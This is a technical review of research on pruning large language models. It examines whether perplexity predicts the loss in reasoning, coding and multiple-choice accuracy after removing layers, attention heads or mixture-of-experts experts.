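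Quick scores based on weights also underestimate the importance of the early layers. In *Shortened LLaMA*, ranking layers by the size of their weights gave a perplexity of 7,721 after a 20 per cent cut and light retraining, and a plain gradient score gave 3,632. Always keeping the first four and last two layers brought both down to about 20. Ranking by measured perplexity did better without this rule, because the ablations had already shown that removing the first and last layers raises perplexity sharply. Quick scores are therefore safest for drawing up a shortlist, from which the final layers can be chosen by ablation.

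## Whether a cheap removal leaves reasoning and answering intact

A model can need a layer to solve problems even if removing that layer barely raises perplexity. *The Perplexity Trap*, a blog post from January 2026, tests this most directly. It removes each of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B and in Mistral-7B-v0.1, one at a time, and measures perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on 100 GSM8K mathematics problems after each of the 64 removals.

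### A sweep of 64 removals

The rank correlation between the rise in perplexity and the change in GSM8K accuracy was −0.083 for Llama and 0.073 for Mistral. If perplexity predicted the damage well, both values would be close to −1. The five Llama layers that raised perplexity least all turned out to matter for mathematics:

| Llama layer removed | Rise in perplexity | *R* | Change in GSM8K accuracy (points) |
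|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.74 | 1.048 | −26 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 1.056 | −25 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 1.058 | −17 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 1.061 | −28 |
| 9 | 1.10 | 1.072 | −21 |

Removing layer 11 raised perplexity less than removing any of the other 31 layers, yet it cut accuracy from 48 to 22 per cent. In Mistral, which started at 37 per cent, removing any one of the five layers that raised perplexity least cut accuracy by 7 to 13 points. Removing the sixth, again layer 11, cut it by 20 points.

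With 100 problems, the standard error is about 5 points for each accuracy and about 6.5 points for the difference between two independent accuracies. Llama's 26-point drop is four times the latter, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the Mistral drops are between one and two standard errors, too small to be convincing individually.

There could still be a weak or moderate correlation. With 32 layers, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.3 for Llama and from −0.3 to 0.4 for Mistral. The author calls the finding of zero correlation robust because both *p*-values are above 0.65, but a high *p*-value means only that the data are compatible with zero. A strong correlation probably doesn't exist, because noise in the accuracies would not hide it. If the true falls in accuracy vary by about 10 points from layer to layer, an error of 5 points shrinks a correlation by only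 about a tenth.

The post's perplexity for the intact Llama model, 15.31, is higher than other reported values. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026), a study of weight pruning, lists 5.84 for the same model, and Sok and colleagues started their head-pruning tests from 7.7 on WikiText-2. The gap between 7.7 and 15.31 is 0.69 nats, about fifteen times the effect of removing layer 11. Short test passages may be the cause, and they could make removing layers that carry information over long distances seem less harmful than it is. The ratios within the sweep are still comparable with each other, but someone should repeat the sweep with standard settings before relying on the order of the layers.

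A repeat would also need more problems. With 1,000, the standard error of a difference falls to about 2 points, and comparing the two models problem by problem reduces it further. Suppose the model with the removal fails 80 problems that the intact model solved and solves 30 that it missed. Accuracy falls by 5 points, with a standard error of about √(80 + 30)/1,000, or 1 point.

### Other single-layer tests

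Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, ran a broader sweep but did not compare the results with perplexity. They removed one layer at a time from instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each pruned model on solving GSM8K problems, writing short programs and summarising articles. Removing certain layers, which differed between models, sharply lowered mathematics and programming scores. Summarisation mostly held up. A few layers, including some early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama, could each be removed with little effect on any task.

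Output length can't be the only reason mathematics scores fell, since summaries also take many tokens to write. Rambling or repetition can't be the only reason either, because the text from Qwen and Llama stayed fluent when the removals were near their worst layers. With layer 24 removed, Mistral kept rambling after giving a valid answer, but its scores did not drop.

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, compared mathematics with factual recall. Zeroing a critical layer of a Qwen or Llama model reduced mathematics accuracy by 60 to 80 per cent, while the largest falls on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, were 10 to 30 per cent.

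These experiments make the blog post's main result more believable, because they show that one layer can matter far more for mathematics than for other uses of language. They don't establish how poorly perplexity tracks that difference, which would require measuring both perplexity and task performance after the same removals. Of the three sources, only the blog post does this.

### The same questions scored in two ways

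Many benchmarks use likelihood scoring, which doesn't require the model to write an answer. The test program supplies the possible answers, the model assigns a probability to each, and the program counts the most probable one as the model's choice. In generation scoring, the model writes text until it reaches an answer, and the program checks what it wrote.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU exam questions using both likelihood and generation. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter under likelihood scoring, but removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in scores when the models had to generate answers. The questions were the same, so the scoring method alone changed which layers looked removable.

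Song, Wang and colleagues attribute the extra damage to multi-step reasoning and coherence over long passages, but some of it could come from simpler failures. A model that knows the answer but forgets the requested format, or doesn't stop, loses points only when it has to write the answer out. Their most striking result is ambiguous in the same way. Removing any one of layers 6, 23 and 35 from Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, in some cases by 50 points or more, and removing certain single heads in layer 35 lowered it by about 60 points. They call these reasoning heads, but layer 35 is the last of the model's 36 layers, where damage acts almost directly on the choice of the next token.

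The location of the important layers also depends on the model. The same study found that Llama-3.1-8B was most sensitive in its early and middle layers on GSM8K, where scores fell by 60 points or more. That region includes layers 8 to 12, whose removal raised perplexity least in the blog post's sweep.

Perplexity and likelihood scoring both use the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed text, so perplexity is closer to likelihood scoring than to generation. An engineer who uses perplexity to choose which layers to remove, then checks the result on multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood, has therefore run two similar checks, and neither requires the model to produce a solution.

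### When perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy disagree

Even likelihood scoring can give a different result from perplexity, because it depends only on how the options rank by loss. Suppose the right answer has a loss of 2.0 nats and the best wrong answer has 2.5. A removal that adds 1 nat to both makes the right answer much less probable, but the model still chooses it. The model would choose wrongly after a removal that added only 0.6 nats to the right answer and nothing to the wrong one.

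*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why the link between perplexity and accuracy varies so much under compression. The correlation was 0.77 for HellaSwag and 0.20 for BoolQ. HellaSwag accuracy also followed perplexity most closely in the two hybrid models.

The same split between tasks can appear within one specialist field. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compressed models for financial work and measured their perplexity on encyclopedia text. Perplexity ranked the compression methods correctly for classification tasks, but not for questions that require numerical answers. GPTQ, which stores weights with fewer bits, had better perplexity than its rival AWQ but worse results on every numerical test. These methods alter weights without removing components, so the results show a weakness of perplexity as a measure, not the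 effect of deleting a layer.

Layer removal can produce an even larger mismatch. Wang, Shen and colleagues, in *Layer as Puzzle Pieces*, compared several ways to cut LLaMA-2-7B by 30 per cent without retraining. Two of their results were:

| Version | WikiText-2 perplexity | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 45.6 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 62.1 |
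| Cut by FuseGPT-MI | 14.94 | 25.2 | 50.6 | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| Cut by LLM-Streamline | 65.84 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 50.9 | 47.2 |

The version with over four times the other's perplexity kept most of its MMLU score, while the other's score fell to the level of guessing. On HellaSwag and the easier science questions of ARC-Easy, the version with lower perplexity scored higher. A user choosing by perplexity would therefore have picked the wrong model for exam knowledge but the right one for plausible continuations.

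Performance on the task itself might be a better guide than perplexity to which layers can be removed. In *Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models*, Jo, Ko and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to read out a prediction after every layer. They measured how each layer changed the uncertainty among the answer options on 1,024 science questions. For Llama-3-8B, their best rule removed the layers that least often reduced this uncertainty.

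With 8 of 32 layers removed by this task-aware rule, the model averaged 60.9 per cent accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests. It averaged 56.6 per cent with either SLEB or Shortened LLaMA, the two methods that choose layers by perplexity. Most of the gap comes from BoolQ, where the task-aware version scored 64 per cent and the other two scored 42. A bias towards answering yes or towards answering no could explain most of that difference. Without BoolQ, the lead shrinks from 4.3 points to 1.3. In Mistral-7B, excluding BoolQ turns a 1.6-point lead over SLEB into a 1.2-point deficit.

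Jo and colleagues therefore give only weak evidence that choosing layers by perplexity removes the wrong ones for multiple-choice tasks. Their tests don't show whether the task-aware rule would preserve the model's ability to write out a solution.

### Dilution and compounding

Perplexity averages over every token in a text, and most tokens in ordinary text have nothing to do with arithmetic. Suppose a component matters on only 0.5 per cent of tokens, and removing it costs 5 nats on each of them. The correct token's probability there falls by a factor of 148, which is a complete failure for most purposes. The average loss rises by

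0.005 × 5 = 0.025 nats

so *R* is only 1.025. This is dilution, and it needs no flaw in the measurement. The ratio is correct for the text as a whole.

Testing on text that contains more of these rare tokens reduces dilution. If they made up 20 per cent of a set of worked solutions, the average rise would be 1 nat and *R* would be 2.7. The same problem arises with long documents, where only a few tokens depend on something far back in the text. Fang and colleagues responded with a version of perplexity that scores far fewer tokens. Veličković and colleagues discuss that work in the 2026 paper described below.

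Compounding is a different problem, and it arises only when the model writes its own text. If each token has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a fatal error, and errors are independent, the chance that a 200-token solution has none is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Even with 99.5 per cent of tokens correct, almost two-thirds of the solutions would contain an error. The remaining 37 per cent is an illustration rather than a forecast, because real models can sometimes correct a mistake and not every wrong token makes the answer wrong.

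Perplexity tests use teacher forcing, which hides how an error affects later steps. A model that would have written "364" instead of "192" has a higher loss on that one token, then receives the correct "192" and continues from there. When it solves the problem alone, every later step uses 364. If the intact model gives each correct token a probability of 1 and the damaged model gives it 0.995, the loss rises by only 0.005 nats per token, a perplexity ratio of 1.005.

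The same arithmetic applies to any ratio measured on a solution. If the model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, a removal with ratio *R* divides the chance of writing that exact solution by *R*ᴺ, where *N* is its length in tokens. With a ratio of 1.005 and 200 tokens, the chance falls by a factor of 2.7. A small average change per token can therefore have a large effect over a long answer, though accuracy may not fall by the same factor because a problem usually has many acceptable solutions.

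Compounding explains only part of the loss in mathematics. Shrestha and colleagues gave their damaged models 200 simple sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and looked only at the first token of the answer, which no earlier mistake could affect. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still sharply lowered accuracy and the probability of the right digit, at roughly the layers where GSM8K scores had dropped. The model had lost some ability to calculate, and retraining only partly restored it in later tests. On encyclopedia text, dilution would make that loss hard to see.

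### Choosing which tokens to score

If dilution causes much of the problem, scoring the right tokens should help. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested this with attention heads in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Mishra replaced each head's output in turn with its mean, measured how much the loss rose, and then pruned the heads with the smallest rises. One ranking used the loss on the reasoning, and another used the loss on the final answer.

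Scoring heads by the loss on the final answer works badly, because the reasoning has usually already stated the answer and the model only has to copy it. The loss on those tokens was between 0.0001 and 0.004 nats, which left almost no signal for ranking the heads. In one reasoning model, a single head out of 336 accounted for 97 per cent of the total measured importance, and the order of the others was nearly arbitrary.

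The choice of tokens used to rank the heads had a large effect in both 1.5-billion-parameter models. With 40 or 44 of the 336 heads removed, GSM8K accuracy was 27.6 points higher in one model and 32.2 points higher in the other when the ranking used reasoning tokens. Accuracy was higher with this ranking in all five repetitions for each model. Ranking heads by the size of their weights left accuracy near 1 per cent in the model with 40 heads removed.

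This is useful evidence that a rise in loss can guide pruning towards a model that still solves problems, provided the test text contains the steps the model needs to perform. Even with the better ranking, only about half the original accuracy remained, because Mishra chose the number of heads to reach that level.

Ranking components by scoring the answer without the reasoning in front of it avoids the copying problem, but it did 27.6 and 35.9 points worse than ranking them by reasoning tokens. Mishra also tried to isolate the heads and neurons that matter specifically for reasoning, and found that protecting them worked less well than protecting components with high overall importance.

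Mishra concludes that perplexity can conceal the damage from pruning, but the loss figures are mixed evidence for this. In the 1.5B reasoning model, ranking by answer tokens raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 3.18 nats more than the better ranking did. Perplexity was therefore 24 times higher, which clearly showed the damage. In a 7B instruction-tuned model, the ranking that gave 20.5 points higher accuracy also gave a loss 0.35 nats higher. Accuracy and loss do conflict here, but the result rests on three repetitions, and the 95 per cent interval for the accuracy gap runs from −7.4 to 38.4 points.

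### Right answers that slip to third or fourth place

Models often use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A change in probability, whatever its size, then affects the output only if it changes which token is most probable. Suppose the right token's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.30 while a rival's rises from 0.35 to 0.38. The loss on that token rises by only 0.29 nats, but the model now picks the wrong token. If the right token's probability instead falls from 0.90 to 0.50 and no rival gets more than 0.20, the loss rises by 0.59 nats and the output stays the same.

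Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, found this kind of demotion in pruned models. They removed individual weights rather than components, and their main method, Wanda, set half the weights of Qwen3-8B to zero. They then asked the intact and pruned models the same 200 questions in each of nine languages, once as open questions and once as multiple choice with likelihood scoring.

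Of the questions that the intact model got right in both formats, the pruned model could answer 28 per cent only as multiple choice. The share was 12 per cent in English, 39 in Swahili and 50 in Bengali. On these questions, greedy decoding missed the first token of the right answer, but that token still had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000.

Sampling several answers per question recovered much of the loss. On a smaller set of questions, pruning cut greedy accuracy from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent, but the share of questions with at least one right answer among ten random samples fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent. The second measure is generous, since a user would still have to identify the right answer among the ten.

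Adding a single worked example to the prompt also narrowed the gap between the intact and pruned models, from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. Wen and colleagues point out that the example may help partly by showing the expected style of answer. One of their cases suggests that style matters. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century". The second answer is vaguer but agrees with the first, and the test counts it as wrong because it doesn't contain the reference answer. Some of the measured failures may therefore be losses of precision or changes of wording.

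The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, and with a second set of questions. It did not hold for small Qwen models, where pruning damaged multiple-choice answers at least as much as open answers. Only the 8B and 14B Qwen versions clearly kept the ability to recognise answers they no longer wrote.

Removing a layer could also demote the right answer, which would be consistent with the drops that Song, Wang and colleagues measured under generation scoring. But removing a layer disturbs the network very differently from pruning weights throughout it, and none of these studies tracked the right answer's rank after removing a layer. That would only require recording the rank of the correct first token in the predictions along with its loss.

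### Confidence can change without accuracy

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. (This is unrelated to calibration text.) If a model gives 100 answers with 80 per cent confidence and 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

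Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention blocks from five Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and left the feed-forward blocks in place. They ranked the blocks by how little each changed its input, not by perplexity. After eight removals, accuracy on eight tests had mostly fallen by less than 6 points. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ARC-Easy, for example, fell from 81.5 to 80.6 per cent after eight removals and to 56.4 per cent after 16.

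Calibration often got worse while accuracy held steady, and sometimes it swung up and down from one removal to the next. The swings were largest on tests with very short answers, where confidence depends on only one or two tokens. Qwen models became better calibrated on tests of whether a text is positive or negative. The researchers suggest that this was not a real improvement in quality, because confidence and accuracy may have fallen together.

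A product that passes uncertain answers to a person depends on the model's confidence being reliable, and an accuracy test won't show whether removing a component has made it less so. Perplexity depends on both accuracy and confidence, so a rise could mean that the model gives more wrong answers or that it gives the same answers with less appropriate confidence.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out how the two trade off in a simplified case. The model chooses between two options, always gives its choice the same probability 1 − γ, and is right in a proportion *a* of cases. Its average loss is then

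*L* = −*a* ln(1 − γ) − (1 − *a*) ln γ

Three invented models show how perplexity can prefer the least accurate one:

| Model | Accuracy *a* | Confidence 1 − γ | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| B | 85% | 0.99 | 0.70 | 2.01 |
| C | 90% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.74 |

Model B has a higher perplexity than A because each of its mistakes incurs a loss of 4.6 nats. With a confidence of 0.99, it would need an accuracy of 89.3 per cent to match A's perplexity. Model C's perplexity is also higher than A's, because its confidence is too low even when it is right. The researchers plot curves that join the combinations of accuracy and confidence with equal perplexity. A model can fall on the higher-perplexity side of a less accurate model's curve. A model with complete confidence has an infinite loss if it makes a single mistake.

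They also checked whether trained models can have worse perplexity but better accuracy. They trained a small Transformer to say whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, saving a copy every 100 steps. On strings no longer than those in training, copies with lower loss were more accurate (*r* = −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, meaning that copies with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The copy with the best accuracy on the long strings had one of the worst perplexities. This is a reason to distrust perplexity most when the test differs from what the model was trained on.

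### A theorem about confident mistakes

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a wrong output can have almost no effect on perplexity if the text is long enough. The task is to copy a string of bits. Suppose a model correctly copies every opening stretch of some endless string α, and gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half. Then for any small margin ε there is a length beyond which, at every length *N*, some string β of *N* bits satisfies

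log-perplexity of β < −ln(1 − γ) + ε

even though the model copies β wrongly. If the model is certain about α, so that γ is 0, the log-perplexity of these failures approaches zero as the strings get longer.

In the proof, β is α with one bit flipped. An earlier theorem shows that the model makes nearly the same predictions for two long inputs if they have the same length, end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions. Given β, the model therefore still writes α, which is wrong in one place. That mistake adds a limited amount to the total loss, and averaging dilutes it over *N* bits. In a string of 10,000 bits, giving the right bit a probability of 0.0001 would add 9.2 nats to the total and less than 0.001 to the average.

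The proof assumes a decoder-only Transformer, the usual kind for text generation, that decodes greedily and whose probabilities never fall below a fixed floor. Its position encoding must meet a technical condition called compactness, which most current methods do. The model must also correctly copy at least one endless string at every length. The log-perplexity in the proof scores each bit after the model's own earlier output, whereas an ordinary perplexity test uses teacher forcing, which scores each token after the correct preceding text.

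Experiments with a small Transformer and Gemma 3 4B compared strings of zeros with strings of zeros ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, their log-perplexities grew closer, while the probability of writing the final 1 fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to the string.

None of this tests ablation, which would require comparing the original and ablated models on the same input. The theorem compares two inputs to a single model. A Transformer with a layer removed is still a Transformer, so the theorem can apply both before and after the removal, and it doesn't predict which version will make more mistakes. It proves that misleading cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are at ordinary lengths. It also doesn't cover hybrids with state-space layers.

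The equal-perplexity curves are more relevant because they compare models, and a removal can change both confidence and accuracy. They show that one pruned model could have lower perplexity than another and still be less accurate. Only measuring both perplexity and generated answers on the same pruned models can establish how often this happens in practice.

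## Removing experts from mixture-of-experts models

Deleting experts shrinks a mixture-of-experts model in memory but leaves the work per token unchanged. For a token vector *x*, each such layer computes

*h*(*x*) = Σ *g*ⱼ(*x*) *f*ⱼ(*x*)

where the sum covers only the *k* experts that the router scores highest, *f*ⱼ is expert *j*, and the gate *g*ⱼ is the weight the router gives its output. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and runs eight of them per token, plus one that always runs. Only about 3 billion of its 36 billion parameters work on any one token, but all 36 billion have to be in memory because the next token may need different experts.

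An engineer who deletes half the experts also deletes their rows in the router, which then picks the best eight of the remaining 128. The model shrinks to 19 billion parameters but still runs eight experts per token. Jha (2026) pruned this model in *Half the Experts, All the Code* and found that generation was no faster.

When an expert is removed, the router sends its tokens to the next-best expert, so the perplexity ratio measures how well that expert replaces the removed one. A removed layer or attention block has no such substitute. Masking an expert in the router gives the same predictions as deleting it, just as zeroing a layer's output gives the same predictions as skipping the layer.

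Removing experts can change the gates, which are the weights the router gives to the surviving experts' outputs. If the router's probabilities are recalculated after deletion, and the deleted experts had held 40 per cent of the total, every surviving gate grows by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Some routers always rescale their chosen gates to add up to 1, which cancels this growth, but others do not. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and found that, with half the experts removed, keeping the scale used in training worked better. In the two models trained without rescaling, adding it lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the model and the number of experts removed.

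### Rules for choosing experts

The common selection rules don't measure loss. They use statistics that a single pass over calibration text provides for every expert at once:

- Routing mass adds up an expert's gates over all tokens.
- Activation norm is the average length of the expert's output vector on the tokens it handles.
- REAP, introduced by Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) in *REAP the Experts*, multiplies the gate by the output length and averages the product over the tokens the expert handles.
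- Random selection is the control.

The rules can give different results, as this example with three hypothetical experts shows. For simplicity, each expert's gate value and the length of its output vector are constant across the tokens it handles.

| Expert | Share of tokens | Gate | Output length | Routing mass per token | REAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.10 | 4 | 0.020 | 0.4 |
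| B | 1% | 0.30 | 5 | 0.003 | 1.5 |
| C | 5% | 0.20 | 3 | 0.010 | 0.6 |

The first expert removed would be A under REAP, B under routing mass, and C under activation norm. Lasby and colleagues average only over the tokens an expert processes, to protect experts like B that are rarely used but contribute a lot when they are.

The same disagreement occurs in real models. When Jha used REAP and routing mass to choose which half of the experts to keep in Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the two selections overlapped by only 52 per cent. Two random halves would overlap by 50 per cent on average.

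### Half of Qwen's experts removed

Jha calculated these statistics on 3.15 million tokens, about 70 per cent of them from coding material. The pruned models then wrote programs for HumanEval+ (164 Python problems) and MBPP+ (378 problems), and the test software ran each program. Jha measured perplexity on separate coding and general chat samples.

| Qwen experts kept | Chosen by | Code perplexity | Chat perplexity | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) |
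|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 5.38 | 5.20 | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| 75% | REAP | 5.42 | 5.80 | 89.0 | 75.9 |
| 50% | REAP | 5.49 | 12.00 | 89.6 | 72.8 |
| 37.5% | REAP | 5.89 | 30.99 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| 25% | REAP | 5.45 | 30.92 | 78.7 | 65.9 |
| 50% | Random | 4.82 | not reported | 31.1 | 27.8 |

Removing half the experts with REAP caused no detectable loss on HumanEval+, though the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −3.1 to +4.3 points, so a small loss is still possible. On MBPP+, which has more than twice as many problems, the score fell by 4.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.6 to 7.7. Most of the damage was to general chat, where perplexity more than doubled.

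The randomly pruned model's perplexity on code was lower than the intact model's, at 0.90 times its value, but its HumanEval+ score fell by 57.9 points. Two more random draws scored no higher, and the three averaged 26.8 per cent. Choosing between the two half-size models by perplexity would have meant picking the randomly pruned one, even though it rarely wrote a working program.

Jha suggests that a random half of the experts preserves the overall distribution of the text, and that teacher forcing hides routing errors that would compound in generation. This could explain why perplexity didn't reveal the damage, but not why perplexity improved. Instruction tuning may have left the intact model overconfident on text written by others, and the damage may have made its predictions less confident. Comparing the intact and damaged models' confidence on the same tokens would test this.

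Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, is an alternative to pruning. At about 13 GB, the half-size Qwen model at 5 bits per weight scored 91.5 per cent on HumanEval+, against 84.8 for one 2-bit version of the full model. With more memory, however, a 3-bit version of the full model took 17.1 GB and beat a 19.75 GB pruned model by 4.8 points on MBPP+. Jha therefore advises quantizing to 3 bits before deleting any experts.

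### The same inversion in gpt-oss-20b

In *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026) found a second case in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They removed a quarter of its experts and measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on GSM8K. MESA is their own selection rule, designed to limit the damage to the worst-affected subject.

| gpt-oss-20b | Perplexity | GSM8K (%) |
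|---|---|---|
| Intact | 126.02 | 88.9 |
| MESA | 107.14 | 92.9 |
| REAP | 145.04 | 89.3 |
| Routing mass | 83.29 | 83.2 |
| Random | 40.95 | 78.5 |

Random removal cut perplexity by two-thirds but gave the lowest GSM8K score. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 76.7 to 33.3 per cent.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute the inversion to training that pushed the router to use all experts almost equally. They argue that with fewer experts available, the router is more likely to pick the strongest ones. But the intact router already picks the four experts it scores highest, so removing experts can only replace some of those four with lower-scoring ones. Their account also doesn't explain Gemma's results, since they classify its routing as normal. Jha found that removing a quarter of Gemma's experts with REAP lowered code perplexity from 12.2 to 10.6,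 while its HumanEval+ score fell from 92.7 to 90.9.

The intact model's perplexity of 126 is suspiciously high. Much smaller models score below 10 on the same kind of text, so plain encyclopedia articles are probably a poor match for what gpt-oss-20b was trained to write.

### Where perplexity ranked the models fairly well

Gemma provides contrary evidence. Jha removed half of its experts using five rules, including a "contrastive" rule that keeps experts that contribute much more to code than to general text.

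| Half the experts kept by | Gemma code perplexity | Gemma HumanEval+ (%) | Gemma MBPP+ (%) | Qwen HumanEval+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing mass | 18.5 | 89.0 | 74.1 | 87.2 |
| Contrastive | 22.3 | 64.0 | 53.4 | 20.1 |
| Activation norm | 24.5 | 61.0 | 57.7 | 88.4 |
| REAP | 25.6 | 76.2 | 51.1 | 89.6 |
| Random | 33.9 | 9.1 | 25.4 | 31.1 |

These scores give a rank correlation between lower code perplexity and success of 0.7 on HumanEval+ and 0.9 on MBPP+. Ranking the five models by perplexity correctly places the best and worst. The main error is REAP, which ranks fourth by perplexity but second on HumanEval+. A random ordering of five models would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine, so this evidence is encouraging but weak.

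Perplexity predicted task performance only when it was measured on text that matched the task. On general chat, the randomly pruned model had the lowest perplexity of the five models, at 54.6, and the rank correlation with the coding benchmark HumanEval+ was −0.2.

The best selection rule also changed with the model. REAP came first on Qwen, but on Gemma it trailed routing mass by 12.8 points. When Jha kept only a quarter of the experts, routing mass failed on Qwen and REAP failed on Gemma. A rule validated on one model family may therefore not work on another.

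Perplexity and accuracy also worsened together in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which Kapusuzoglu and colleagues used for comparison. Removing a quarter of its experts raised perplexity from 4.78 to 6.00 with REAP, 8.31 with random selection, 14.35 with routing mass and 16.43 with MESA. GSM8K scores were 35.0, 20.7, 3.0 and 3.5 per cent respectively, against 31.4 for the intact model. *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) likewise presents a method that improved both perplexity and average task accuracy in two other models. It averages results over six random draws, noting that a single draw can look competitive by luck.

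### A chat template can reverse the ranking

An instruction-tuned model normally receives text inside a chat template, which adds markers showing who is speaking. Adding this template to the coding test set raised the intact Gemma model's perplexity from 12.2 to 170.8, a factor of 14. On one sample, perplexity rose from 13 to 417. The model was nonetheless working properly and solved 92.7 per cent of the HumanEval+ problems.

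When Jha measured perplexity with the template, pruned versions of Gemma with lower perplexity tended to write worse code, the opposite of the pattern on plain text. Using the same template for every model therefore doesn't make the comparison reliable.

Leaving the template out doesn't always work either, because on plain text several pruned versions of Qwen had lower perplexity than the intact model. Jha therefore used the template for Qwen and plain text for Gemma. Before pruning, it is sensible to measure the intact model's perplexity with and without the template. If the two results differ several-fold, ranking the pruned versions requires checking their generated answers as well as their perplexity.

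### Text for choosing experts and text for testing them

A pruned model's ability to solve problems can depend on the calibration text. Ali and colleagues removed half the experts from OLMoE, a small open model, and let the router choose among the rest. When they selected the experts using general text, the model scored 0.7 per cent on GSM8K. When they used GSM8K's training problems instead, it scored 44.3 per cent, close to the intact model's 45.5.

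Multiple-choice tests would have missed much of this kind of damage. Three models kept 92 to 97 per cent of their multiple-choice accuracy when a quarter of their experts, chosen using general text, were each replaced by their average output. They kept only 5 to 65 per cent of their GSM8K scores and at most 17 per cent of their scores on two programming tests.

Ali and colleagues also found that perplexity could be a poor guide to what should replace a deleted expert. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, rerouting tokens with rescaled gates gave a lower perplexity than using average outputs (19.70 against 22.74), but the loss of multiple-choice accuracy was 45 per cent larger with rerouting.

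Perplexity gave better guidance when researchers measured it on answers that the compressed models had written. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) compared REAP with a method that merges experts, using two models and five tasks from a web-hosting company. When the intact model scored each compressed model's answers, lower perplexity went with higher quality in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.70. When each compressed model scored its own answers, the pattern held in all ten combinations, and the average correlation was 0.80.

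The intact model can score the pruned model's answers, which already contain the pruned model's mistakes, but this requires generating the answers, and an engineer who has them can often check them directly. Direct checks also catch failures that an average may miss. When REAP removed half of Qwen3-30B's experts, the number of email templates that ran on to the length limit rose from 6 to 102 out of 2,000. Broken formats and similar failures accounted for 92 per cent of the fall in the email score. Rasymas and Kvedaras had to exclude the answers that ran to the limit when they used the intact model for scoring.

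### How small a component perplexity can resolve

Jha measured the effect of each expert in Qwen on loss directly, instead of relying on the usual statistics, which may only be proxies. The experiment used 2,000 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run disabled a random half of the experts and the second disabled the other half, on the same tokens. An expert's importance was the average difference in loss between the runs without it and the runs with it.

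The importance scores were mostly noise. Scores from one half of the data had a correlation of only 0.05 with scores from the other half. The two sets of 64 most important experts in a layer shared 16.7 experts on average, compared with the 16 expected by chance. A model pruned using these scores produced degenerate text.

A rough calculation shows why. Each difference in loss combines the effects of all 10,240 experts, so the other 10,239 act as noise when estimating any one of them. Suppose the effects simply add and vary independently with variance σ². After *N* pairs, the variance of the error is about 10,239σ²/*N*. With 1,000 pairs in each half of the data, the expected correlation between the halves is

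1 / (1 + 10,239/1,000) ≈ 0.09

even if nothing else adds noise. The measured 0.05 is therefore about what this design could deliver, and it doesn't show that experts are interchangeable. Raising the correlation to 0.8 would take roughly 80,000 pairs. Even then, the scores would describe an expert's importance when half the others are missing, which may differ from its importance in the intact model.

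Removing one expert at a time avoids that noise but requires 10,240 runs to measure very small effects. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports the effect of larger removals in OLMoE, which runs 8 of 64 experts per token in each layer. Removing seven of the eight raised the average loss by 0.02 to 0.43 nats, depending on the layer. A typical expert does about 1/64 of a layer's work, so removing it would raise the loss by roughly 0.0003 to 0.007 nats. The effect also varies widely between tokens. In the last layer, removing seven experts raised the median token's loss by less than 0.02 nats, but one token in twenty had an increase of at least 2.6 nats, so a short test text could easily give the wrong ranking.

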